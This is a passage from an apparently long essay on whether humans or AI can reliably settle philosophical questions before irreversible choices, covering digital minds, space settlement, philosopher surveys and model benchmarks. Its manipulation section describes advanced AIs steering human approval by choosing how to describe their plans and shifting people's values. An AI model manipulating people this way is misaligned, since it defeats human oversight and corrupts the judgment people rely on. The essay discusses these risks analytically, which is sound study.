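| Infinite or very large worlds | Possibly more than this universe contains | Using up resources, or fixing a doctrine in place |
| How to divide space | Control of nearly all the resources humanity will ever have | Early owners who keep what they claim |

Mistakes about digital minds are hard to correct, whether we give them too few rights or too many. Forethought observes that much past moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and built movements. Companies could remove this source of correction by designing digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude. If digital minds instead received full voting rights and multiplied faster than humans, they would soon form a majority. A later generation that thought granting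 those rights was a mistake would need digital minds' votes to reverse it.

Population ethics is the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, and caution requires less sacrifice here. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of the wellbeing in it, so a billion lives at level 4 are worth 4 billion. On a critical-level view, each life contributes its wellbeing minus a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 10, each of those lives counts as −6, and creating them made the world worse by 6 billion. A society that cannot decide between the two views can leave a planet empty for now, because it can populate the planet later but cannot decently empty it once people live there.

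Dividing up space probably fits premise 4 best. Forethought expects the first wave of settlement to capture essentially all the resources humanity will ever have, and thinks it could come within years or decades if AI causes explosive industrial growth. Under a first come, first served rule, whoever moved fastest could get most galaxies. Equal shares could give many galaxies to people who would squander them, and some environmentalists would object to any settlement. Carlsmith includes early decisions about space among those that could be existential. Even in this case, a temporary ban on claims would keep the question open if governments could enforce it, so the deadline depends partly on politics.

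### Manipulation

Carlsmith thinks people may be able to put off space policy until they have safe, instruction-following AIs to help with it. He is more worried about manipulation, because most of the advanced AIs that people consult, including those helping with safety research, will probably be able to manipulate them.

What counts as manipulation is a philosophical question, and the answer is clear only in extreme cases. Brainwashing is manipulation, but people disagree about emotional rhetoric. A highly capable AI would face such questions constantly, since it could predict and control people's reactions far better than a parent can a child's or an advertiser a customer's. Carlsmith thinks people care deeply about not being manipulated, and that it would be an existential catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated humanity.

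Carlsmith's usual remedy is for the AI to ask people for guidance, but that may not work for manipulation. The situation may be too complicated to explain, as when an AI must judge an exchange involving a million other programs, or there may be no time. Explaining it may also raise the question of what counts as manipulation. If the AI can tell that people will approve of its plan when it describes the plan one way and reject it when it describes the plan another way, then it chooses their answer by choosing the description. Carlsmith therefore makes manipulation an exception and wants the AI itself to be able and willing to apply the concept as people would want.

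Sometimes the AI could give people both descriptions so that they would notice their own inconsistency. But it would still have to decide which of the many possible descriptions to include. A rule against influencing people at all would stop it from explaining anything. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay called a world where this problem arises "absurdly dangerous". On that view, nobody should build such an AI until people understand manipulation much better.

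Persuasive AI could also corrupt people's values. This damage can be hard to detect, because people whose values have shifted under an AI's influence will judge the shift by their new values and may well approve of it. A company could unintentionally cause this across a whole society by training an assistant to please its users. Forethought adds the possibility of ideas that people are likely to adopt merely by considering them, and unlikely ever to give up. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai treats manipulation as a danger even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

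We can only guess how strong this effect would be, because nobody has observed a superintelligence. But of the errors considered here, corrupted values seem most likely to be both early and permanent, because they damage the judgment people would need to correct other mistakes.

### Settling for less than the best

Some critics think Dai asks for too much. In 2019, commenters on his posts disagreed about whether people should hold out for an optimal future or accept a pretty good one. Moorhouse has some sympathy with accepting a pretty good one. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (April 2026), he warned that measuring everything against the best feasible future can make a world worth a tiny fraction of it sound barren, even though that world might contain none of today's harm and pain.

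Someone who would be content with such a world needs fewer correct answers than someone who wants an optimal future, and can ignore larger universes and most of population ethics. But even the common-sense utopia requires that non-biological beings suffer very little, and nobody can tell whether a society has met that condition without knowing which programs can suffer. The utopia also assumes that people are free, which raises the question of manipulation again.

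Others argue that people can get most of what they want without agreeing on the answers. In moral trade, people with different values strike bargains that each side thinks improve the world. Suppose one group wants a common-sense utopia and another wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the first takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy within reach, the second gives up one part in 20 billion and both get nearly everything they hoped for. If most people cared little about digital minds but could treat them well while giving up little, a minority who cared a great deal could offer them something in return for doing so.

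Groups can also pool their resources. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers people who care somewhat about shared moral goals, such as ending factory farming, but care more about their own projects. For example, a thousand such people might have one unit of money each. A unit is worth 1 to someone who keeps it and nothing to anyone else, while a unit spent on the shared goal is worth 0.01 to each of the thousand. Acting alone, everyone keeps the money. If they all agree to contribute, each gets 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 instead of 1.

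One participant in a 2026 online discussion of Dai's views argued on these grounds that philosophy is not the main bottleneck. The participant thought that securing perhaps 80% or 90% of the future's value through philosophy and politics together would be far easier than securing all of it. The participant also worried that Dai would use a problem too broad for anyone to solve to argue for policies with very serious downsides, such as a pause.

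The 80% or 90% is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's estimate. He and Moorhouse consider trade the most likely route to a future that achieves at least half of what was possible, yet he puts the expected value at only 5% to 10%. They expect trade to work well when groups want different things and badly when they want the same resources for incompatible purposes. If two groups both want to fill the universe with worship but disagree about the god, neither has much to offer the other. Someone indifferent to animals could also threaten to torture them unless an animal lover pays, and if people carry out even a few such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good that trade achieves. A small ruling group might leave out the people with the best values, and a majority might ban whatever a minority values most.

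Trade removes the need for everyone to be right, but the best values gain nothing from it unless somebody with bargaining power is right. Trade may also make mistakes more permanent. Forethought expects superintelligence to make contracts unbreakable, which would help strangers trust one another but would also hold people to bargains they made while confused about what they valued.

### Options in the wrong hands

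If nobody knows the answers, it seems sensible to keep every option open and let later, wiser people decide. MacAskill uses the term "viatopia" for a society that can guide itself toward a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests that it would have very little existential risk, include a wide variety of moral views, and make its major decisions through careful reflection. In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he argued against locking in today's best guesses because they may contain errors people cannot yet see.

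The value of keeping options open depends on how well later decision-makers choose. Suppose one of two paths is worth 100 and the other nothing, today's best guess has a 60% chance of being right, and waiting doesn't reduce the value of either path. Committing now is worth 60 on average. Keeping both paths open is worth 90 if later decision-makers would choose correctly 90% of the time, and 60 if they would do no better than people today. If persuasive AI had left them right only 30% of the time, keeping both open would be worth 30, and committing now would have been better.

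Better tools for thinking would not guarantee better choices. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent advisers to clear up many factual and logical errors, but people may pick advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do now. They may also reject advice that would require them to give up something they love. A man choosing a birthday present for his partner would probably not be swayed by learning that, after centuries of reflection, he would stop giving his partner's interests any special weight. Wealth may not make people much more altruistic either. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year on their fortunes and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that amount.

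Reflection could also drive people's views apart. A slight difference in direction barely separates two walkers after ten meters, but it leaves them far apart after a hundred miles. This divergence is a failure if there is a right answer, because most people will miss it. If there is no right answer, each person may reach views that suit them, and trade can settle much of the remaining disagreement.

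The prospect of poor judgment in the future is a reason to commit now only if people today judge better, and the way they treat animals and the distant poor gives little reason to think they do. Someone who expects later generations to be no wiser should expect keeping options open to improve decisions only if people use the time to improve how they reason.

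## How reliable human philosophy is

Premise 2 is that humans are not yet reliable enough to answer the philosophical questions on which a good future depends. People who accept this usually complain that philosophers disagree, make avoidable errors and are overconfident, and that most other people hardly reflect on these questions at all. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because two careful philosophers may disagree when the evidence is thin, and a whole profession can agree on something false.

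### How philosophers divide

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the results of a late 2020 survey that asked professional philosophers up to 100 multiple-choice questions. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, most of them in English-speaking countries, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Respondents could accept an answer, lean toward it, choose several or reject them all, so the figures below do not add up to 100%.

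| Question | Share accepting or leaning toward each answer |
|---|---|
| Which approach to ethics is right? | Virtue ethics (good character) 37%; deontology (duties) 32%; consequentialism (results) 31% |
| Newcomb's problem | Take two boxes 39%; take one box 31% |
| Are any flies conscious? | Yes 35%; no 38% |
| Are any future AI systems conscious? | Yes 39%; no 27% |
| Does a person survive if a digital emulation replaces their brain? | Survives 28%; dies 54% |
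| Is there a real external world that we can know about? | Yes 80% |
| Is abortion in the first trimester permissible? | Yes 82%; no 13% |

Newcomb's problem is an example of such a split. A person can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor that is almost never wrong has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the person to leave the open one. If one of the two choices is correct, at most 39% of respondents leaned the right way and at least 31% leaned the wrong way.

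Average accuracy therefore can't be higher than the share of the most popular answer, but it can be lower, because the most popular answer may be wrong. Most philosophers once accepted the definition of knowledge that Gettier attacked, and 24% of respondents still do.

So disagreement proves that many philosophers are wrong, but it may still be possible to find out who is right. Some of the 39% may have excellent reasons, but a company that wants advice can't identify those philosophers without judging their arguments itself. Disagreement also doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly, and 70% of respondents thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

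The survey may overstate how much philosophers disagree, because questions that everyone considers settled are uninteresting to ask. It may also understate disagreement, because about 80% of respondents placed themselves in the analytic tradition that dominates English-speaking departments, and Bourget and Chalmers included no questions from non-Western traditions.

Thirty of the questions came from a similar survey in 2009. Among people who answered both times, the net shift on most positions was under 2%, which Bourget and Chalmers take as support for the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds. Opposite changes cancel out, so more people may have changed their minds than the net figure shows. Some of the larger shifts across whole departments came from younger philosophers who had not taken the first survey.

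### Whether expertise protects judgment

One way to detect errors without knowing the right answer is to change a detail that should make no difference, such as the order of two questions, and see whether people's answers change. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) ran the first large test of this kind on philosophers, reported in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, and found that order affected philosophers' judgments of moral dilemmas about as much as other people's.

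Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave expertise a better chance to help. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants judged versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In one version the person flips a switch that sends the boxcar down a sidetrack, and in another the person pushes a hiker in front of it. Of all participants, 24% rated the two acts as morally equal when the switch came first, compared with 45% when the push came first. The philosophers' shift was not reliably smaller than that of the other participants.

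Wording had a larger effect. Participants read about a disease that would kill 800 people. One program would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. On average, both save 200. Some participants read the same options described by how many people would die. In this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, but only 32% did when they were described in terms of lives saved. In the comparison group, the figures were 83% and 43%.

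Half of the participants were also told to consider other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long on the trolley cases as the other participants, but the effects were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already knew the cases, had stable opinions about them, or were experts on these specific issues.

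Some of these effects may not be errors. A person might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the two descriptions differ in meaning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that the same wording should then have had the same effect on the second scenario each person saw, and that experts should have recognized the intended meaning. But one of their own earlier findings did not replicate. In 2012, they found that the order of the cases changed how many philosophers endorsed the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect (62% against 46%). In the follow-up, the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence that irrelevant details alter philosophers' general principles is therefore weaker than the evidence that such details alter their judgments about single cases.

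In a preregistered study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested ethicists and laypeople for five kinds of bias. In one scenario, participants rated whether someone should divert a shark from five swimmers toward a fisherman, with the result described either as saving the five or as killing the fisherman. Across all the scenarios, wording influenced both groups, and the effect was somewhat smaller for ethicists, though not to a statistically significant degree. Individually, only the lives-saved versus deaths wording clearly affected ethicists, while laypeople also responded to the wording of the shark case. When Schwitzgebel asked about this apparent advantage for ethicists, Wiegmann acknowledged that the laypeople's shark result would no longer be significant after correcting for multiple tests. Neither group showed another supposed bias, judging one's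 own conduct differently from someone else's.

Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, argues that the usual method of ethics survives these results. Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, defend a limited form of philosophical expertise by separating the different practices that make up philosophical work. One can also object that order affects eyesight too, yet nobody concludes that people should stop trusting their eyes. Philosophers also usually return to a case over years, while colleagues look for mistakes, rather than judging a series of unconnected cases within a few minutes.

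These are good reasons not to treat the experiments as a measure of philosophy as a whole. A doctor might be as easily swayed by wording as her patients and still diagnose far more illnesses correctly than they could. The results are more worrying for decisions that people make quickly, relying on someone else's description of the options. An adviser who could raise the share of philosophers favoring an option from 32% to 79% by rewording the choice would have a lot of power over them. An advanced AI would pose the same danger if it chose how to describe its own plans.

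There is also evidence that philosophical training helps. Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, used records of 649,511 American undergraduates, including 4,843 philosophy majors. Students with high verbal scores were more likely to choose philosophy, so Prinzing and Vazquez adjusted for pre-college scores. Philosophy majors still ranked first among all the majors studied on the verbal section of the main graduate admissions test (573 against 540) and on the law school test, which is largely a test of logic (157 against 155). They also ranked first on a questionnaire about curiosity and careful thinking, although the answers were self-reported. The adjustment may be incomplete, since the college entrance test had no section devoted to logic.

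Philosophers can be scored on these tests because the tests have answer keys, but there is no answer key for whether a program suffers. Skill at spotting bad inferences should help a philosopher, but it can also help someone defend a mistaken view.

### Confidence and reflection

The lack of an answer key also makes overconfidence hard to measure. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Nobody can score philosophers this way on their central questions.

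When PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, ran the 2009 survey, it also asked 727 people, 438 of them professional philosophers or PhDs, to predict the results. Bourget and Chalmers (2014) concluded in *What do philosophers believe?* that philosophers have quite inaccurate beliefs about how opinion divides in their field. Misjudging colleagues' views is different from being wrong about free will or knowledge, but it could make people overconfident if they think more experts agree with them than really do.

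Philosophers can also be overconfident as a group, whichever answer is right. If they split evenly between two incompatible answers and each felt 90% sure, at most half would be right. The surveys recorded whether people accepted a view or only leaned toward it, not how sure they were, so they don't establish that philosophers are overconfident in this way.

Psychologists often measure reflectiveness with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Many people think of 100 minutes, but the answer is five. People who have studied philosophy do much better than average on such questions, and Prinzing and Vazquez found in earlier work that students already did so in the first week of an introductory course. Philosophers are therefore unusually reflective to begin with, and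 most of the people who will make decisions about AI are not philosophers. But checking a sum is very different from examining one's values, and the claim that most people never examine their values rests mainly on everyday observation.

### Dai's list of human flaws

Dai's case against human reliability is wider than any of these studies. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he lists eight flaws:

- People have no workable moral framework, because the main theories of ethics all have serious problems.
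- They are bad at philosophy and at long-term strategy.
- They don't realize how bad they are at both.
- Human morality works in practice as a kind of status game, and in most places careful thought about strategy and philosophy earns no status.
- People care a great deal about power and rank, which not everyone can have, but seldom discuss this when they plan to improve the world.
- They are easy to manipulate through flattery, hero worship, infatuation, spirituality or plausible philosophical arguments.
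- They don't understand the nature of philosophy, so they don't know even in principle how to repair many of the other flaws.
- They underestimate how many flaws there are and how these interact, and so put too much faith in partial solutions.

Dai cites Ayn Rand's Objectivism and the dialectical materialism of Marxist states as examples of persuasive but damaging philosophy. His examples of poor calibration are FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 and whose leaders had hoped to do as much good as possible with their profits, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in its early years, when it hoped to build Friendly AI itself. He thinks both overestimated their competence in philosophy and strategy.

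A commenter who liked the idea of self-correction rejected most of the list, saying that FTX looked like fraud and bad incentives. Another added that the disaster would not have happened if FTX's founder had followed ordinary moral rules, which suggests that people do have a workable framework. Dai could answer that trusting one's own calculations over ordinary rules is the overconfidence he has in mind, but the example doesn't show which reading is right. A few famous failures also don't show how often ambitious people judge their own abilities correctly. The first commenter similarly argued that competence varies widely and that a general statement about "humans" hides the variation.

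The same reader thought that the low status of philosophy might be useful. G. K. Chesterton advised people not to remove a fence until they know why it was put there. A society that gave its highest honors to reflection might get little done, and the desire for status motivates much useful work. People also defer to institutions partly for reasons unrelated to the quality of their output, and the institutions might collapse without that deference. This is a fair warning against abolishing status-seeking, but status-seeking can still distort people's thinking, and its social benefits don't make status-seekers better judges of philosophical questions.

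On the missing moral framework, the commenter argued that moral rules developed because groups that followed them survived, and that philosophers later tried to summarize those rules in neat theories. On this view, the theories have problems because the rules they summarize are untidy, and there was never a single correct theory to find. If so, Dai would have to name the questions that people must answer before they do anything irreversible. That seems a reasonable request, and the list would probably include questions about digital minds and manipulation.

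The commenter suggested that the main bottleneck was coordination. Governments have struggled to act together on climate change, and without such cooperation nobody can contain the risks of AI or give humanity time to correct itself. Dai mentions poor coordination only in passing because he limited his list to flaws that seem hard to fix even with AI assistance or more intelligent humans. The two positions are compatible, since people need coordination to gain time, and they need better judgment to use that time well. But if coordination is scarcer than good judgment, humanity may never get the chance to work on the flaws Dai lists.

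Another reader suggested an easier goal than improving people, which is to prevent the few mistakes that nobody can undo. Societies learn by trial and error, the reader argued, so they will correct themselves as long as their mistakes remain small and slow enough to survive. On this view, the case against humans depends heavily on premise 4. Some philosophical work also remains, because people have to recognize irreversible mistakes before they make them.

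### Three thousand years of progress

Ord told Dai that he was very sympathetic to Dai's position but was not sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. The phrase needs a standard of comparison, such as how well humans do mathematics or what some other mind could achieve. Humans could fall short of both standards and still be the best philosophers who have ever existed. Premise 2 requires only that humans are not good enough at philosophy for the decisions they are about to make, which is easier to assess. For example, the survey's split over future AI systems suggests that people are not yet ready to decide how to treat digital minds.

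Ord bases his optimism on some three thousand years of progress rather than on people today. Much of that progress came in very hard conditions, when few people had the ability and freedom to think about such things and those few had little contact with one another. He expects the process to succeed if humanity removes the traps in which it could get stuck and allows enough time, ideally thousands of years. He also notes that past progress needed no formal structure, and he expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

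Academic philosophers disagree about how much progress their subject has made. Eric Dietrich holds that there has been none, and that Aristotle would be lost in a modern physics class but could join in a philosophy seminar. David Chalmers, who also ran the surveys, thinks that philosophy has made progress but that philosophers have not converged on the truth about their big questions as scientists have about theirs. Daniel Stoljar argues that philosophers have solved many of their old problems, and that people overlook this because new problems have taken over the old names. In the 2020 survey, 42% of respondents thought that philosophy had made a lot of progress, 47% a little and 4% none, though they were judging their own profession.

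Stoljar's argument gives some reason to expect that people will eventually answer today's philosophical questions too. But it doesn't imply that they will answer any particular question by a given date, and Dai's argument is about questions with deadlines.

Moral progress is harder to establish than progress in logic, because people judge it by their current values. If values had drifted at random for three thousand years, the latest generation would still find that history had moved toward its own opinions. Ord's case is stronger where people in the past could have recognized the improvement by their own standards, as when someone exposed a contradiction in their beliefs.

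Two commenters on *The Long (Self-)Correction* also explained the progress differently. One credited a large network of people with different blind spots, who pointed out one another's errors as ideas slowly spread. The other credited technology. Machines and paid services made it cheap for the rich to do without slaves, and cameras made it riskier for public figures to behave badly. This commenter thought that people themselves had hardly changed, since most say they oppose cruelty to animals but still pay for it. If so, a change in incentives could reverse the gains even if nobody refuted the moral arguments for them.

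Dai also bases his hopes on this unexplained record. He and Ord disagree more about how fragile the process is, since Dai thinks it could go permanently wrong even if humanity were safe from every other danger.

A process that has worked for unknown reasons deserves some trust while conditions stay much the same. A farmer whose well has never run dry can expect water next year, but has less reason to expect it after a mine opens next door. Persuasive AI and irreversible choices would greatly change the conditions for human thought, so philosophy's past success seems a better reason to protect human philosophical thinking than to assume it will survive those changes.

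But what people should protect depends on which explanation of the progress is right. If it came from many independent critics, the priority is to keep people from all consulting the same few sources. If it came from mistreated groups who fought back, the priority is to preserve such groups' power to protest. If it came from growing wealth and better technology, halting technological progress to protect philosophy might stop what had been improving it.

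## Whether AI will lag in philosophy

If people are not reliable enough to answer these questions, they might build AI that is. Premise 3 is that AI is not yet reliable at philosophy and that progress in other fields will not make it so. Dai bases the prediction about progress mainly on how companies train AI.

### Training without an answer key

A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, which gives it a broad ability to continue arguments, good or bad, as their authors would. Developers then have it attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Scoring is easiest in a verifiable domain, where people or machines can check answers reliably and with little effort. For example, a program can pass or fail its tests within seconds, and software can check every line of a fully formal proof.

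Dai argues that philosophy and long-term strategy offer neither plentiful data nor fast, cheap feedback. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) reports that an expert takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a critique of a short argument. If a training run needed a million such ratings at ten minutes each, 83 experts could produce them in about a year of full-time work, which a large AI company could afford. The company would have more trouble finding experts who agree on which answers deserve a high score. And if the experts sometimes mistake a clever bad argument for a good one, training will reward the model for producing more like it.

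Dai thinks AI could slow philosophy down, not just speed it up less than other fields. AI might get better at inventing plausible ideas and persuading people of them than at making real progress, or it might convince people that their own bad ideas are good. Commercial incentives probably make philosophy lag further, since a company earns money more directly from automating engineering than from automating ethics.

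Many other fields lack quick answers too, but Carlsmith points out that they often have substitutes. Nobody can check a forecast for 2040 today, but a developer can grade the same forecaster on next month's events. Engineers can test a method for arguing that a system is safe by using it first on systems where a mistake would do little harm. Ethics has no such substitute. People can observe what philosophers come to agree on, but the agreement may be mistaken. Carlsmith expects AI to gain philosophical ability eventually, but he thinks the timing matters because people will want to use earlier systems for safety work. Those systems may need specialized data and a lot of tedious engineering.

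### The comparison with badly drawn hands

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, a post from January 2024, Dai compared AI doing philosophy to image generators drawing hands, a well-known weakness. Stable Diffusion, for example, could draw an impressive landscape but might give a hand six fingers or two thumbs. Dai found this unevenness more striking than the mistakes themselves, because a human artist who could paint landscapes that well would at least get the number of fingers right.

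Hands are hard for image models to learn because they take many poses, a single picture shows only part of a hand, and hands are small and blurry in most training images. Philosophy has some of the same disadvantages. Good examples are scarce and make up little of the available text, and much of what people label as philosophy is unhelpful. But developers can improve hands by taking more photographs and using what anatomists know, and almost anyone can see whether the result is right. Dai could not find equivalent remedies for philosophy.

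Dai noted in the discussion of *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* that image generators later became much better at hands. His account had predicted this improvement, so it is not evidence that AI will improve at philosophy in the same way. He added that four leading models of early 2025 still miscounted the eight fingers in a picture, with three answering ten and one answering twelve.

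One reader suspected that the landscapes had as many errors as the hands, and that people didn't notice them. That would weaken Dai's claim about uneven ability, but it would make the analogy more worrying for philosophy, because a reader may need years of training to notice that a premise has changed its meaning partway through an argument.

Trained readers may also disagree about whether a text is good philosophy. Another commenter imagined an AI that wrote in the style of the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. Many analytic philosophers would call its output bad philosophy, and some of Derrida's admirers would say the same of analytic work. Dai hoped to understand what both traditions are doing before deciding between them. He guessed that if advanced AI arrives before that, developers will choose the training texts according to their own taste.

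A critic objected more generally that people will notice if AI is bad at philosophy and so will not trust it with important decisions, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that could not do mathematics. The critic added that economic policies are just as hard to judge, since they can look good and turn out badly, so there was no reason to single out philosophy. Dai replied that societies can probably recover from bad economic policies. He also worried that AI might come to sound much wiser without getting better at philosophy. Almost nobody trusted the models of 2024 with philosophy, but many people might trust such a system, and it would then be hard to talk them out of it.

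### The tree of arguments

Checking a philosophical conclusion means working through Dai's tree of arguments and counterarguments. Suppose, for illustration, that every argument has five replies. The first round then has 5 replies, the second has 25, and the sixth has 15,625. Reading all 19,530 replies across the six rounds, at ten minutes each, would take more than a year and a half of full-time work.

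A large number of possible arguments does not by itself make any one of them hard to check. If a proof has 100 steps, with five possible moves at each, the mathematician chose it from 5¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, but a checker has to read only those 100 steps. In philosophy, however, a new objection can always overturn an old argument, so a reader cannot be sure of one line of argument without knowing something about the others.

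The tree may also be smaller than the calculation suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, a blog post from May 2026, explains why projects to map debates as premises and objections keep failing. Even the claim that lockdowns hurt the economy leads to questions about how much they hurt it, compared with what, and how to weigh prosperity against civil rights. In *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, Jamie Joyce (writing as justjamiejoyce) accepts that the number of questions explodes but replies that a good map is supposed to show this. She also describes the result as a graph, not strictly a tree. A graph could be smaller, because the same question about civil rights may come up on a thousand branches and one good answer would serve for all of them.

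Joyce hopes to use the map to find where evidence exists. For lockdowns, some of it may be in an obscure government report. But for a question like whether a program suffers, the map may repeatedly lead to intuitions that people do not share. Dai observes that philosophers who have read the same literature still reach very different conclusions. AI can write the missing branches quickly, but a person who has read them all must still weigh them, and people also differ in how they do so.

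### Thinking without a laboratory

Philosophy's lack of experiments can also be a reason for optimism. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told Dai in 2026 that he expects AI to speed up philosophy less than mathematics and coding but more than science and technology. Philosophy requires only thought, so it doesn't have to wait for experiments as science does.

Suppose a scientific project takes six months of thinking and six months of experiments, and AI does the thinking 100 times as fast. The thinking then takes less than two days, but the experiments still take six months, so the project goes only about twice as fast. With the same speedup, a philosophical project that used to take a year of pure thought would take less than four days.

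Dai reached a similar idea while answering a question about what to do without a pause in AI development. He called it plausible that AI could accelerate philosophy and strategy much more than science, because science may have to wait for "feedback from reality". He was not sure what followed from this. Davidson granted that AI will not speed up philosophy at all if it can't do philosophy properly, but thought AI systems had been pretty good at it so far.

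Both predictions rely on the fact that philosophers run few experiments, so they seldom have to wait for results but also have few results to correct them. Whether the first effect outweighs the second depends on whether people can usually find their own errors by thinking carefully. Mathematicians can, with help from proof. If philosophers are less able to do so, a hundredfold increase in speed might produce a century's worth of both scholarship and mistakes in a year.

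Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, argues for the more hopeful view in *Can AI do philosophy?*. He points out that people know many things they can't check, such as that stars continue to exist after they pass out of sight forever, and he thinks they also know some difficult philosophical truths. Humans didn't evolve to solve Newcomb's problem, but they evolved a general ability to reason, and philosophical ability came with it. Developers will select for clear thinking much more directly than evolution did, so he expects advanced AI to do better than humans. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions.

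This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that learning philosophy without feedback is impossible, since humans have done it. But the result can be unreliable. If one of the two choices in Newcomb's problem is right, at least 31% of the philosophers surveyed in 2020 leaned toward the wrong one. A related difficulty, which Bentham's Bulldog recognizes, is that reasoning may only make beliefs more consistent with one another. A mind that starts with the wrong intuitions could then become perfectly coherent and remain wrong. Dai's 2010 example of an agent that can never question its starting probabilities shows that such a mind could also be highly intelligent.

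An AI's starting intuitions might be worse than ours if some intuitions depend on experience. A system that has never felt pain might not understand why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that models learn many intuitions from human writing, and that today's models classify pointless agony as bad. This reply works for familiar cases, which people have written about at length. It is less reassuring about digital minds, because a model can't learn the correct intuitions about them from human writing if humans don't have those intuitions.

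### How well models judge arguments

Current models seem to Bentham's Bulldog to reason about philosophy better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. The dataset by Cooper and colleagues allows a more systematic comparison. They call questions "conceptual" if they have no accessible right answer and no accepted method but arguments can still make progress on them. They collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, about half of them written by models. Experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target was and how successfully it attacked that target, and then gave it an overall score.

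One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, that all of her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken because a person can report a belief without sharing it, and the three experts who rated the critique gave it 0, 0 and 0.05. They gave between 0.95 and 1 to another critique, which found the hidden moral claim in the second premise, since that premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic, gave the mistaken critique 0.9 and praised its precision in several fluent paragraphs.

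That was one of the model's largest errors. To measure performance across the dataset, Cooper and colleagues checked whether models ranked critiques of the same text in the same order as the main expert rater. When a model reversed two critiques, the error was the difference between her scores, so reversing critiques she had scored 0.45 and 0.43 counted as an error of 0.02. Random ranking gave an average error of 0.173. GPT-5, the best model tested, scored 0.080, and the much older GPT-3.5 scored 0.158.

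On a second measure, which compares the scores themselves, other human experts came closer to the main rater than GPT-5 did. On the 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld also rated, his average error was 0.139 and GPT-5's was 0.208. The gaps were similar for two other experts. Some of the difference may come from how a model uses the scale rather than from poor judgment. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the best models were starting to approach experts.

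These results give some support to each side. Newer and larger models generally did better, so general progress seems to carry over to philosophy, contrary to the strongest reading of premise 3. But the "thinking" modes, in which a model reasons at length before answering, made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1 improved slightly, from 0.090 to 0.086, and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it does not transfer to conceptual questions. Dai's account predicts such a failure to transfer, but the models date from mid-2025 and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

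*ArgBench* (2026), which combines 46 existing tests of argumentation, also suggests that models are weak at judgment. Across five families of models, assessing the quality of an argument was the hardest of five skills, harder than finding arguments in a text or generating them. Asking the models to write out their reasoning helped most with assessing quality. This is compatible with the earlier result from Cooper and colleagues, who had all their models write out some reasoning and measured the effect of additional training in it.

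A model's weakness in judging could be hard to see in its own writing. Cooper and colleagues noticed that models sometimes seemed to make a correct point by accident, and a reader who stopped there would have been impressed, but the next few lines showed that the model had not understood the point.

The human ratings are also evidence against Dai's claim that philosophy offers no usable feedback. When experts spent seven or eight hours discussing a sample of 52 critiques, they settled nearly all their large disagreements, leaving three. They also agreed about the strength of a critique when they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. Developers could therefore train a model to recognize good arguments with some confidence. However, one person supplied most of the ratings, and a model might score well by recognizing style, since the longer critiques that the experts wrote were almost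 always strong. People may also still disagree about the answer to a philosophical question after agreeing about every argument.

### Moral reasoning, decisions and worldviews

Tests of moral reasoning have the same limitation. *MoReBench* (2025) scores models' analyses of 1,000 moral dilemmas against more than 23,000 criteria written by people. The criteria reward a model for noticing relevant considerations and reasoning well about them, whatever it recommends. Neither a model's size nor its results on other reasoning tests predicted its score well, which is some evidence that moral reasoning does not simply follow from other abilities.

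A low score might also mean that the criteria left something out. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) investigates this by having models write their own criteria for 100 of the dilemmas and rescoring the original answers under human, revised and model-written criteria. Whenever a capable model disagrees with the answer key in ethics, researchers have to ask whether the model or the key is wrong, a question that rarely arises when they test mathematical ability.

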